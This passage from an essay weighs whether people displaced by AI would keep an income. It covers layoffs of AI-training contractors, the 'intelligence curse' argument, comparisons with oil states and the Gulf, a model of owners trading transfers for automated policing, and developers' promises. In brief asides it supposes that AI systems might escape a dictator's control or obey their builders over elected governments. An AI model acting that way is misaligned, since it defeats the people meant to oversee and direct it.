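The cause is also disputed in Google's case. Citing a Wired investigation, *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that more than 200 contract workers who rated the company's AI lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Their programme required a master's degree or a doctorate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, Google was reportedly developing a model to rate answers, and some workers feared they were training their replacement. But many believed they lost their jobs because they had complained about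 pay. They had tried to form a union, and two had filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that handles such disputes. Google said GlobalLogic, the contracting firm, was responsible.

The largest case involves Mercor, a startup that hires people to train models for companies such as Meta and OpenAI. In November 2025 it ended a Meta project called Musen, which employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that several workers had recently heard the project would run until the end of the year. Mercor soon offered them similar work at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. One worker who accepted said that the tasks were the same, and that people had wanted to boycott the new project but could not afford to. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash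 over alleged pay cuts* reports that some had already lost promised hours during pauses in Musen. Mercor called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" without specifying what was wrong, and said it tells contractors that the work is temporary.

If the worker's account is right, the people on Musen lost almost a quarter of their pay because they were easy to replace, even though somebody still wanted their work. Such work also seems irregular, judging by Mercor's own figures. The company said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, or roughly $50 each. At the average rate its chief executive claims, $95 an hour, $50 covers about half an hour of work per contractor per day.

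Better-paid professionals now do this work too. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes doctors and lawyers training AI through Mercor, and former investment bankers reportedly helping OpenAI teach its models the work of Wall Street's junior staff. Axios expects senior work to follow. A former banker loses nothing when AI takes over a job he left years ago, so he can sell his knowledge of it for less than a current junior would need to charge. The people who will lose their careers as a result have no say in the sale.

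### Jobs that companies never advertise

So far, early redundancy among ordinary employees has mostly meant reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. About a third of the hiring reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Most of the others came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

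Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for their range, not to be representative, so "two thirds" is not an estimate for American business as a whole. But other companies describe the same thing. Neely reports that the finance chief of ServiceNow, a software company, said in October that greater efficiency was letting it hire fewer people.

The low number of dismissals also leaves out many contractors who lost work. Huxiu reports that nine of the companies cut back on outside contractors in areas such as software, customer support and legal work, and that one finance company dropped more than 100. Many of these contractors were overseas, so their lost work doesn't count as American layoffs.

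A company can also shrink its workforce quickly without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of its staff leave each year, this will halve its workforce in a little over four years.

One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Managers then found it hard to persuade the existing reviewers to take on twice the work. Some could finish a review in two minutes, while others still took more than ten, and the managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up. The existing reviewers still had some power over the pace of work, unlike the applicants the company no longer planned to hire.

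The new firms in the study began with small staffs. Six startups estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many people, and one spends 90% of its operating budget on AI and 10% on staff. But the people they didn't hire can't all be counted as displaced, because some of these startups might not exist if they had to pay four times as many people.

### New lessons, new checks and a shortage of experts

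Each new thing a developer wants its model to do creates demand for people who can already do it. Annotation can therefore continue as an occupation even if no individual annotator stays in it. In an article excerpted by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza accepts that the number of people doing data work may keep rising. But he expects each job to last only until machines can mimic it, and he expects experts to eventually run out of skills to sell.

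Suppose it takes five years to become a credit analyst and six months to record what an analyst knows. A developer that moves steadily from one field to the next might always employ 500 specialists, but at six months each, a thousand people would pass through those jobs every year. Each would then need years to learn something else worth recording, so the demand for new examples would delay their redundancy only by months.

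Workers who check AI output stay useful longer than those who supply examples, because each new piece of output needs its own check. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. This fits the falling share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires. But experienced people leave a record each time they accept or reject an AI's work, so their intuition protects them only as long as new cases differ from the recorded ones. In Wang and Wong's formula, some people stay necessary only if δ stays above zero. δ could stay above zero indefinitely in a field where the facts and problems keep changing,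 but not in one where they mostly repeat.

A shortage of experts might also force companies to start hiring juniors again. Neely warns that a company that stops hiring them for five years will have no mid-level experts in ten. One company in the study decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could now query its data with AI. But juniors learn what to question by writing and defending those queries. Some engineers at Anthropic already worried in 2025 about losing the deep skills they need to supervise AI. One law firm in the interviews has partly solved this problem. Its junior lawyers no longer write certain first drafts, so they learn judgement by reviewing the AI's drafts with senior colleagues.

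Whether other firms do the same depends on how long they expect to need experts. Suppose a firm loses $50,000 a year on a junior for five years and then gains $100,000 a year from her as an expert. It gets its money back after seven and a half years. If it expects AI to match experts in seven, it won't train her, even though it will still need experts until then. It may not train her even if it expects AI to take longer, because a rival could hire her away as soon as she becomes profitable. If AI then takes fifteen years, the firm will have given up a gain of $750,000, and it will be bidding for the few remaining experts against other firms that made the same choice.

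## Whether owners would still need people's consent

A person no company needs as a worker, customer or saver can still vote, disobey or join a revolt. If owners need her consent, or at least need her not to fight them, they have a reason to share their income with her regardless of how much she produces.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect this reason to fail too. They use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens to incentives once AI can do the work and people in power no longer gain by investing in everyone else. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue roughly as follows:

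1. States and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can affect who stays in power.
2. AI that does all the work will bring in the taxes and profits instead.
3. AI will also make it harder for people to threaten whoever is in power.
4. States and companies will therefore lose most of their reason to look after people.

A government that taxes wages collects more money if its people are healthy and educated, so clinics and schools partly pay for themselves. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rivals wanted to hire them. A government that gets its money from a few AI companies has much less to gain from a school. Drago and Laine accept that many parents would still want a human teacher, but nobody in power would profit from paying one.

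They also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5% across the countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. The closer it gets to the share Saudi Arabia gets from oil, about 75%, the further the curse has advanced.

The argument would be weak if it relied on work alone, because rich countries spend heavily on pensions for people who will never work again and don't expect to get the money back in tax. But pensioners vote, so they fit the second reason in step 1. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, and on whether people without work can still remove or frighten those who pay them.

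### Countries that live on oil

Drago and Laine base their model on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave most of their people poor. A ruler who sells oil can pay for an army and a palace without taxing anyone, so he loses little if his subjects are sick or illiterate.

Their first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It is a poor test because most of that wealth is still in the ground, and because the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war, instability and authoritarian rule.

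Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. Writers on AI sometimes miss this difference. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty". That is hard to reconcile with a child death rate below a third of the Middle Eastern average.

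Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its ruler's fear of losing power. They argue that oil rulers pay for welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government, because clinics and schools draw away its supporters. Brief protests don't have this effect, and neither do separatist movements, because governments usually fight those with soldiers. Oil revenue lets a ruler afford both soldiers and schools. In their comparison across countries, oil-rich states that faced such a mass movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil-rich states that did not. The results for primary schools were mixed.

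This partly supports the intelligence curse. Eibl and Hertog agree that an oil ruler who feels safe will usually enrich himself and neglect everyone else. But Omanis got their clinics even though the state had little financial need for their work, so rulers may still provide for people who have lost their economic value, as long as those people can threaten them.

Drago and Laine doubt that this will help people after automation. They argue that the ruler still has no wish to pay and could return to repression once the danger has passed. Eibl and Hertog expect the opposite, because cutting a welfare programme gives opponents a cause to unite around, and Oman's child death rate was still falling decades after the threat that prompted the spending. Drago and Laine's other objection is harder to answer. They expect AI to detect nearly every serious plot, and cheap armed drones to defeat the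 uprisings it misses.

Norway shares its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. Its national fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway already had a stable democracy, working courts and honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for people in established democracies, but not for people elsewhere.

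Scholars also disagree about how common the resource curse is. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Eibl and Hertog identify a statistical problem in many studies, which compare an oil state with countries that have the same GDP per person even though oil itself raises GDP. A poor country that strikes oil is therefore compared with countries that became rich by educating their workers, and it looks bad by comparison.

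Oil is an imperfect guide to AI, and the comparison could make AI's effects look worse or better than they would be. Oil states have mostly been poorer and less democratic than the countries where the leading AI developers work. But an oil ruler still needs human officials and soldiers, and AI could replace the soldiers. He also has some reason to develop his people's skills before the oil runs out, a reason that doesn't apply to AI, which won't run out.

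### Mechanize's case for shared prosperity

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, expect full automation to make most people much richer. Their first example is children, who once worked on farms from as young as five. When machines made their work unnecessary, society sent them to school and banned most child labour. Children's lives improved even though they had lost their economic value.

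The children's case is a good counterexample to the idea that people must work to be looked after. But the children had parents who loved them, earned wages and could vote. They were also going to become workers, so a state that paid for their schooling could expect a return. An unemployed 50-year-old accountant has no one like those parents to support her, and under full automation nobody expects her to become productive later.

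Barnett and colleagues' second argument is that public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. Much of it goes to elderly and disabled people. They calculate that if American GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults more than $150,000 a year on average.

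The money for social spending would exist, but it is less certain that the government could collect it. Much of today's revenue comes from taxes on wages, most of which would disappear under full automation, so owners would have to pay far more in taxes. Social spending also rose during a century when employers and armies needed ordinary people, so we can't tell from the trend whether societies become generous because they are rich or because workers force them to.

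Comparing countries helps a little. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) reports that in 2019, income before taxes and benefits was about as unequal in the United States (0.505) as in Finland (0.512). After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395 and 0.273. Ova, an independent researcher, argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent revolution. If so, Finland would have to be much closer to revolution than the United States, which seems unlikely. Elections, parties and habits must explain a good part of the gap, which supports Mechanize's view. It also means growth alone doesn't determine how much a country redistributes.

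#### Who the migrants in Qatar stand for

Barnett and colleagues' most vivid example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. They argue that after full automation, AI systems will do the migrants' work and all of humanity will live like the citizens.

This works well as a picture of production, since a small group can clearly live in comfort on other people's work, but it leaves out how anyone gets into that group. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Qatar* (2026) puts the minimum wage at about $274 a month, roughly a twentieth of the minimum pension for citizens. Migrants do nearly all the work and sometimes strike over unpaid wages, despite the risk of arrest and deportation. Citizens are rich because the law gives them a claim on the gas revenue, while being needed has not made the migrants rich.

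Qatar pays its citizens generously although it hardly needs their work, which fits poorly with the intelligence curse. The Qatari case fits Mechanize's view just as poorly, because a displaced worker might become like a Qatari citizen but might also become like a member of the Ghufran clan. Qatar has stripped members of this clan of citizenship since 1996. The state does not rely on the work of those left stateless or count them as members. They lack access to jobs, schools and health care, and they get none of the subsidies that citizens receive.

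Kuwait shows how quickly a government can shrink the privileged group. It has taken citizenship from more than 50,000 people since September 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026), though Global Voices' *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf* (2026) puts the figure at just over 42,000. The emir had dissolved parliament in May 2024, and the courts cannot review the revocations. The government says it is correcting fraud. bne IntelliNews also interprets the policy as a way for a state short of money to reduce the number of people entitled to benefits. That motive can't explain every case, because more than half of those affected were women who had become citizens by marriage, and the government promised that they would keep their benefits, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship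 to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). The revocations continued in December 2026, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

Most of the world's people are citizens of countries without a leading AI developer. Barnett and colleagues say the risk of destitution seems quite small "for citizens of high-income democracies", but they offer no similar assurance for anyone else.

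#### How much power the rich have

In response to the fear that rich people would block redistribution, Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich have so far failed to block it. In their view, campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and the rich would have abolished progressive income tax long ago if they could get their way.

By contrast, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), cites studies finding that wealthy Americans have far more influence on policy than the middle class or the poor. Both claims could be true if the rich win most disputes that get little public attention but lose when they attack a popular programme such as state pensions.

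Another possible explanation for the survival of progressive taxes is that the rich accept them to keep the peace. Carvalho attributes much of European elites' willingness to share wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to their fear of riots and strikes. If he is right, today's taxes reflect the power workers have had, and they are weak evidence of what taxes the rich would accept if workers could no longer strike or riot effectively.

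### What rights rest on

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes the dispute as being about how deep society's decency goes. On what he calls the "thin veneer" view, rights and welfare exist because people could otherwise stop working or revolt, so both will disappear when those threats do. On the "deep utopia" view, which he attributes to Mechanize, people share once there is enough for everyone.

Leicht rejects both. He thinks institutions and values would persist by inertia for some time after full automation, then decay. People today support unemployment benefits partly because they can imagine needing them. A small class of owners who had never feared losing a job might come to see payments to the millions who had never worked as charity, and the recipients as freeloaders. Cuts would come slowly, and by the time anyone was sure the arrangement was failing, people would lack the leverage to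 restore it.

He cites America's recent cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even a very rich country may cancel small, useful payments. The example fits his view rather well, since many recipients had received aid for decades without a vote in American elections or other leverage, until one government chose to end it.

The amounts might be small if AI makes everything cheap, but Leicht doubts that a modern standard of living would become very cheap to provide. A medieval peasant's way of life would cost very little today, yet nobody sells it. Products improve and become more expensive, and some services stay expensive because people can't automate them or don't want to.

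Carvalho describes a way the decay might happen faster, which he calls a "tail risk" (unlikely but very bad). In this scenario, governments first exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data to keep up with rivals abroad. The companies then buy their suppliers and customers, or raise prices once other firms can't do without them. As wages disappear, the state depends on these companies for tax and has to bargain with them over how it may spend the money.

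A second part of Carvalho's argument doesn't require a few companies to dominate. A feudal lord could be cruel, but he needed peasants to grow his food, a steward to run the estate and a blacksmith to shoe the horses, and he had obligations to them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make household robots. The robots grow the family's food, make its clothes and look after the house. The family no longer sells anything or pays wages, so there are few transactions to tax, and it may rarely meet anyone outside its own class.

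The tax problem looks solvable, because a government can tax land, factories and robots whether or not they produce anything for sale, though it would need the power to make the family pay. The social separation is harder to legislate against, and it would weaken the fellow feeling that Leicht's inertia depends on. Neither writer offers evidence on how long the process would take.

### What people could still withhold

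People with no income can't threaten to withhold taxes, and a general strike by people without jobs would harm nobody. The staff of AI companies are an exception for as long as the systems need them. But a person's vote counts the same whatever they earn. If ten million unemployed people can elect a government that taxes AI companies, they have leverage over those companies even if the companies need nothing from them.

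An election only helps if somebody carries out the result. Tax officials must collect taxes, courts must rule against owners who refuse to pay, and police must enforce the rulings. If AI systems do these jobs and obey the elected government, voters may be more powerful than they are now. If the systems obey the companies that built them, those companies can refuse to pay a tax that voters approved.

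Owners may also find it cheaper to persuade voters than to ignore them. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval and can pay to influence what people want. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, elites have more reason to keep the public divided. Competition between elites can reverse that incentive, so voters would be safer with several rival owners than with one.

Military service has sometimes given ordinary people their strongest claim on those in power. Drago and Laine cite the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantrymen, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. An army of drones would concentrate power again, perhaps more than bronze did, since the charioteers were still people who could change sides.

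One of the main reasons repression fails is that soldiers and police refuse to carry it out. Eibl and Hertog list such defections among the risks that persuade rulers to pay for welfare instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI loyal to a dictator could perform the key functions of his state, which would remove that risk. However, the dictator might lose control of the AI himself. Some of this technology is already in use. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial recognition systems after unrest, and that this helped suppress it.

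*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disagrees about who benefits. It argues that authoritarian states control people by threatening to punish them, which doesn't deter AI systems, and that these states would also have more unemployed and angry citizens. The point about punishment holds where AI systems are unreliable or an enemy has tampered with them, but an obedient system doesn't need threatening. Anger alone also didn't sway the oil rulers Eibl and Hertog studied, who responded to organisation.

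Organised anger may also fade. In Ova's model, people revolt when their living standards fall far below what they are used to, but they gradually get used to less. The period in which they are willing to revolt lasts about

(1/γ) × ln(Δ/ε)

Δ is the size of the fall in income, ε is the smallest fall that would make people revolt, and γ is how fast they adapt. Suppose Δ is eight times ε. If people take 1.4 years to get used to half of any loss, the owners are in danger for 4.2 years. If people take 3.1 years, the danger lasts 9.3 years. Owners who could survive that long would then be fairly safe. Because nobody gets used to starving, the model suits people who have lost a comfortable life better than people who can't afford food.

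A temporary threat also gives people a reason to ask for more than money. Ova argues, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that a promise of future payments isn't credible if the crowd will soon go home, but that having the vote lets people defend those payments later.

### When policing costs less than paying

An invented example shows how these threats might enter a purely selfish calculation. Suppose a group of owners pays 10 million people $20,000 a year each, or $200 billion in total. If the owners stopped, they would face a 5% chance each year of a successful revolt that cost them $10 trillion. Paying removes the danger. The owners therefore keep paying only while

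cost of the transfer < chance of successful resistance × loss it would cause

The owners pay the $200 billion transfer because a 5% chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $500 billion. Now suppose they can buy automated policing for $50 billion a year, which cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 1%. Refusing to pay the transfer then costs them $150 billion, made up of $50 billion for the policing and $100 billion in expected losses. That is less than the transfer, so they stop paying it, even if people are just as angry as before.

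| Situation | Yearly cost of paying | Yearly cost of refusing | What the owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated policing, 5% chance | $200 billion | $500 billion | Pay |
| Automated policing, 1% chance | $200 billion | $150 billion | Refuse |
| Same policing, but the same standard of living costs a tenth as much | $20 billion | $150 billion | Pay |
| Same policing, but owners have ten times as much to lose | $200 billion | $1,050 billion | Pay |
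| Ten times as much to lose, and policing cuts the chance to 0.1% | $200 billion | $150 billion | Refuse |

Better policing doesn't always end the payments, because full automation would also make owners richer and goods cheaper, and both changes make peace more worth paying for. The people in the example would lose their payments only if policing improved faster than those two changes combined, and nobody knows whether it would. Even if the payments survived, they might stay at $20,000 while the owners' wealth rose tenfold, since a selfish owner pays only what keeps the peace.

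The owners might also try paying less. With automated policing, they would gain from any transfer below $150 billion, or $15,000 a person, that still prevented a revolt. But Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a small share of oil wealth can trigger conflict, while handing over a large share can prevent it.

The calculation also treats the owners as one person. Suppose there are a hundred owners, who each pay $2 billion and have $100 billion to lose. If one stops paying, the transfer shrinks by 1%, and the chance of revolt might rise from zero to 0.05%. That owner saves $2 billion and adds only $50 million to its own expected losses. Every owner has the same incentive to stop paying, much as each firm in the AI Layoff Trap gains by automating too much. So even if selfish owners agreed that the payments were worthwhile, they would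 need a government to tax them all.

### The Highland Clearances

Landowners in the Scottish Highlands lost first a military and then a financial reason to keep many people on their land. Clan chiefs had wanted many tenants because tenants could fight. After the failed Jacobite rising of 1745–46, the British government disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' courts, and a large following became much less useful. Sheep farmers could pay far higher rents than the families living in the glens. From the late eighteenth century, many landowners evicted those families and leased the land for sheep.

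At first, landowners on the west coast and in the islands still wanted the people as workers. They moved many of them to small plots by the sea to gather and burn seaweed for kelp, an ash used in glass and soap. To keep these workers, landowners supported an 1803 act that made emigration more expensive. The price of kelp collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars. In the 1840s the potato crop failed, and some of the same landowning families began paying for their tenants' passage to Canada and Australia.

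Not every landowner behaved this way. The chief of the MacLeods on Skye fed people during the famine until his money ran out, and he then had to leave his castle and take a job as a clerk in London.

The Highlands are good evidence that long-standing ties between owners and residents can break down when the residents' work loses its value, and that this can take several generations. They are weaker evidence that the residents must lose permanently. In the 1880s the smallholders, called crofters, refused to pay rent and occupied grazing land, and the government sent police and marines against them. But the crofters had sympathisers in the cities, and an 1884 act gave many crofters the vote. They elected their own members of Parliament in 1885, and in 1886 Parliament gave them secure tenancies and a right to fair rents.

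By then most of the people evicted in the earlier clearances had died or left. Those who left could usually find work in a Glasgow factory or on a Canadian farm. Under full automation, they would have had nowhere to sell their labour.

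## What developers have promised, and whether competition lets them deliver

The MacLeod chief fed his tenants until he ran out of money and had to take a clerk's job in London. A well-meaning AI developer could also run out of money, or it could change its mind while it still had plenty.

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells his bookkeeper that he hopes to look after her once software takes over her work. He has expressed a wish. If he tells all the staff that the firm will pay her half her salary for life, he has made a public promise, and breaking it would embarrass him. If he buys her an annuity from an insurance company, she will keep getting the money even if he goes bankrupt or sells the firm. Only the annuity is a binding commitment, because she can enforce it whatever he later wants.

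### Amodei's remark about pay without work

Amodei makes one of the most direct statements about income after work in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026. He writes that companies should first look for creative ways to reassign employees. He thinks that in the long term, in a very rich world where many companies are far more valuable, it "may be feasible to pay human employees even long after" their work has lost its economic value. He says Anthropic is considering "a range of possible pathways" for its own employees and will share them "in the near future".

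"Feasible" describes what companies could afford, so the remark about pay is at most a wish. The only promise is to publish the plans for Anthropic's staff, and more than nine months later the company does not appear to have done so. Its June policy proposals include no such plans.

The cost would depend on what "pay" means. Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). At that rate, paying 1,000 people who had stopped working would cost over $1.2 billion a year, while giving each of them a pension of $100,000 a year would cost $100 million.

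Amodei's remark also covers only employees, not contractors, the juniors a company never hired, or people who lose their jobs at the companies that buy its AI. He expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, and describes all his remedies, including this one, as ways to "buy time" until AI itself can help redesign the economy.

### The policy proposals

Anthropic (2026) set out a fuller programme in June, its Economic Policy Framework, which covers three levels of American unemployment.

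At about 5%, it calls for the government to provide investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, wage top-ups for workers who have to take worse jobs, and tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff. At about 10%, it calls for automatic extensions of unemployment benefits and monthly payments for people who have used them up. It would also support rules and incentives to slow firms' displacement of workers.

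For a scenario in which unemployment exceeds any historical peak, Anthropic lists possible taxes, including levies on AI use, and ways to share the revenue, including a basic income. But it writes, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario." Its proposals are therefore least definite for the scenario closest to full automation. Anthropic also expects revenue to be harder to raise in that scenario, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than profits.

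Parts of the framework fit badly with Amodei's January remark. Anthropic argues that when unemployment lasts for years, benefits should move towards the same floor for everybody, because paying people in proportion to their old salaries becomes harder to justify. By that reasoning, a lifetime salary for a former Anthropic engineer would be hard to defend while a former accounting clerk received the floor. Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one because they tie income more closely to having a job, as pay from a former employer would.

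OpenAI published its own proposals in April. Fortune (2026) reports that they include incentives for firms to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers", a four-day week without a pay cut, and a public wealth fund. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists safety nets that expand automatically. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and a "starting point for discussion", so it doesn't commit the company to any of them. Fortune (2026) reports that some critics regard the proposals as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

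Other developers have offered less. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk has made predictions similar to Amodei's, but these predictions don't commit him to paying anyone.

| Statement | What kind it is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may be able to pay people whose work has lost its value (Amodei) | Wish | An amount, a duration and a contract |
| Anthropic will publish plans for its own staff (Amodei) | Promise | The plans |
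| Anthropic is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" | Promise | A law that says what the share is |
| $200 million for policy research and $150 million for fellowships (Anthropic) | Promise with a price | Any income for displaced workers |
| Anthropic's co-founders will give away 80% of their wealth (Amodei) | Promise by individuals | A deadline, and a say for displaced workers in who benefits |
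| Shorter weeks and incentives to keep staff (OpenAI) | Suggestions for discussion | Somebody who agrees to carry them out |

The $350 million comes from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which announced the framework. The sum is the most concrete item in the table, and Anthropic could reasonably cite it as evidence of good faith. But nothing in the table gives a displaced worker a claim she could take to court.

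Some developers have tried to bind themselves through their legal structure. Amodei cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust provides an outside check, but the mission is much broader than protecting the incomes of people who lose their jobs. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that any further profit would serve its mission. In October 2025 it restructured and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Legal structures bind a company more than public promises do, but people with enough power over the company can still change them.

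The sincerity of these promises is hard to judge. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, points out that the January essay doubles as marketing, because Amodei recommends precautions that his company uses as selling points. Kahn doesn't think this makes Amodei insincere, and there is little reason to assume that it does. Even a sincere developer might be unable to pay, which is the harder problem.

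### Why a loyal firm might lose

Anthropic makes this argument itself. It wants any rules on the pace of displacement to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not".

Suppose two accounting firms each charge $100 to prepare a small company's accounts and spend $80 of that on staff. An AI system learns to do the job for $20, and does it better when people don't intervene. One firm replaces its staff and cuts its price to $60. The other keeps its staff out of loyalty. It can hold its price and lose its clients, or match the new price and lose $20 on every set of accounts. Either way it eventually runs out of money, and its staff lose their jobs too, a little later than the first firm's.

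The first firm would probably start by hiring fewer juniors, then use a recession as the occasion for layoffs. Once the AI could do the managers' work, competition would put the same pressure on their jobs.

The argument is strong for the accounting firms, but it assumes that clients can switch easily, that the loyal firm has no other source of profit, and that loyalty means keeping people in their jobs. These assumptions don't always hold for AI developers.

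#### Large profits and monopolies

A developer that earns $10 billion a year can spend $1 billion on people it doesn't need and still make money. But its profit probably depends on having a better model than its rivals, who may catch up and can meanwhile spend on chips what it spends on former staff. Its shareholders may also want the $1 billion for themselves, and can replace the managers unless the founders control enough votes. Kahn noted in January 2026 that Anthropic and most similar companies were still making heavy losses. While a company is losing money, it needs investors to fund this kind of spending.

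A monopolist could afford to be generous for much longer than a company with rivals, because no one could undercut it. It could no longer claim that competition kept it from paying people. But it would have no new reason to pay them, and it could be in a strong position to resist a government that tried to make it. People who hope a dominant developer will look after them are relying on the character of whoever controls it.

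#### When the customers do the dismissing

An AI developer could keep all its own employees and still help put millions of other people out of work, because its customers would make most of the layoffs. The developer could afford to keep paying its own staff largely because they are a tiny fraction of the people affected. Suppose it has 5,000 employees and its customers use its models to eliminate five million jobs. Paying each employee $50,000 a year would cost $250 million annually, while paying the same amount to everyone its customers displaced would cost $250 billion.

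A developer could try to influence how its customers use AI. Amodei distinguishes between companies that use AI to do the same work with fewer people and those that use it to do more with the same number. He says Anthropic is thinking about how to steer customers towards the second use, but concedes that any competitive AI company will have to serve both kinds of customer. If Anthropic refused to sell to a bank that planned layoffs, the bank could buy from OpenAI or Google.

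#### Pay for staying at home

The competition argument is weaker against Amodei's idea of pay without work than against keeping people at work. A firm that keeps unnecessary people at work pays their wages and is also slowed by the delays they cause. If it sends them home on full pay, it still pays the wages but avoids the delays.

Suppose an AI system can settle 1,000 insurance claims a day at a profit of $10 each, but only 200 if a clerk has to approve every one. Requiring her approval costs the insurer $8,000 a day in lost profit, plus her $200 wage. If the insurer pays her $200 to stay at home instead, it loses only the $200. Her pay would be a fixed cost, like rent on an empty building, and it wouldn't change the price or output that earned the insurer the most. The insurer could therefore work as fast as its rivals.

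Fixed costs can still bankrupt a company. General Motors had to support hundreds of thousands of retirees while competing with foreign carmakers whose newer American factories had few retirees. It went bankrupt in 2009, for this and many other reasons. A developer supporting many former employees would have the same disadvantage against a startup that had never employed anyone.

A tax on every developer would remove much of this disadvantage, at least between companies in the same country. Anthropic accepts this point, writing that voluntary action by companies cannot replace government rules that bind them all equally. The competition argument, if it is right, supports taxing all developers more than it supports excusing any of them.

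### What a well-meaning developer should charge

A developer also affects workers through its prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what a company that cares about more than profit should charge for AI that can do people's jobs. (Restrepo is the Yale economist who advises Anthropic.)

They start from a standard result called Lerner's rule. If *P* is the price, *MC* is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, a company makes the most profit when

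(*P* − *MC*)/*P* = 1/ε

Suppose a job costs $50 to do with AI and ε is 3. The most profitable price is $75, because the $25 above cost is a third of the price. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number *M*, which reflects everything the company cares about. *M* is 1 if the company cares only about profit, and 0 if it cares only about getting the most total benefit from AI, in which case it sells at cost. At an *M* of 0.5 it would charge $60, and at 1.2 about $83.

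A developer that cares about both welfare and job stability has to choose between cheap AI for consumers and slower disruption for workers. Concern for welfare pushes *M* down, because a company with no close competitors keeps its price high by selling less AI than people could usefully buy, and a lower price would make many goods cheaper and benefit more people. But a lower price also reduces what a call-centre worker, for example, can earn. Concern for job stability therefore pushes *M* up, since a higher price gives her more time to find other work.

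Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to 525 American occupations, each facing an AI that does the work at half the human cost. They compare developers with different aims:

| What the developer cares about | Price above cost at first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total benefit | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and job stability | More than 32%, especially for low-paid jobs | 50% |
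| Profit, welfare and job stability | 33% for the lowest-paid jobs, 15% for the highest-paid | 20% |

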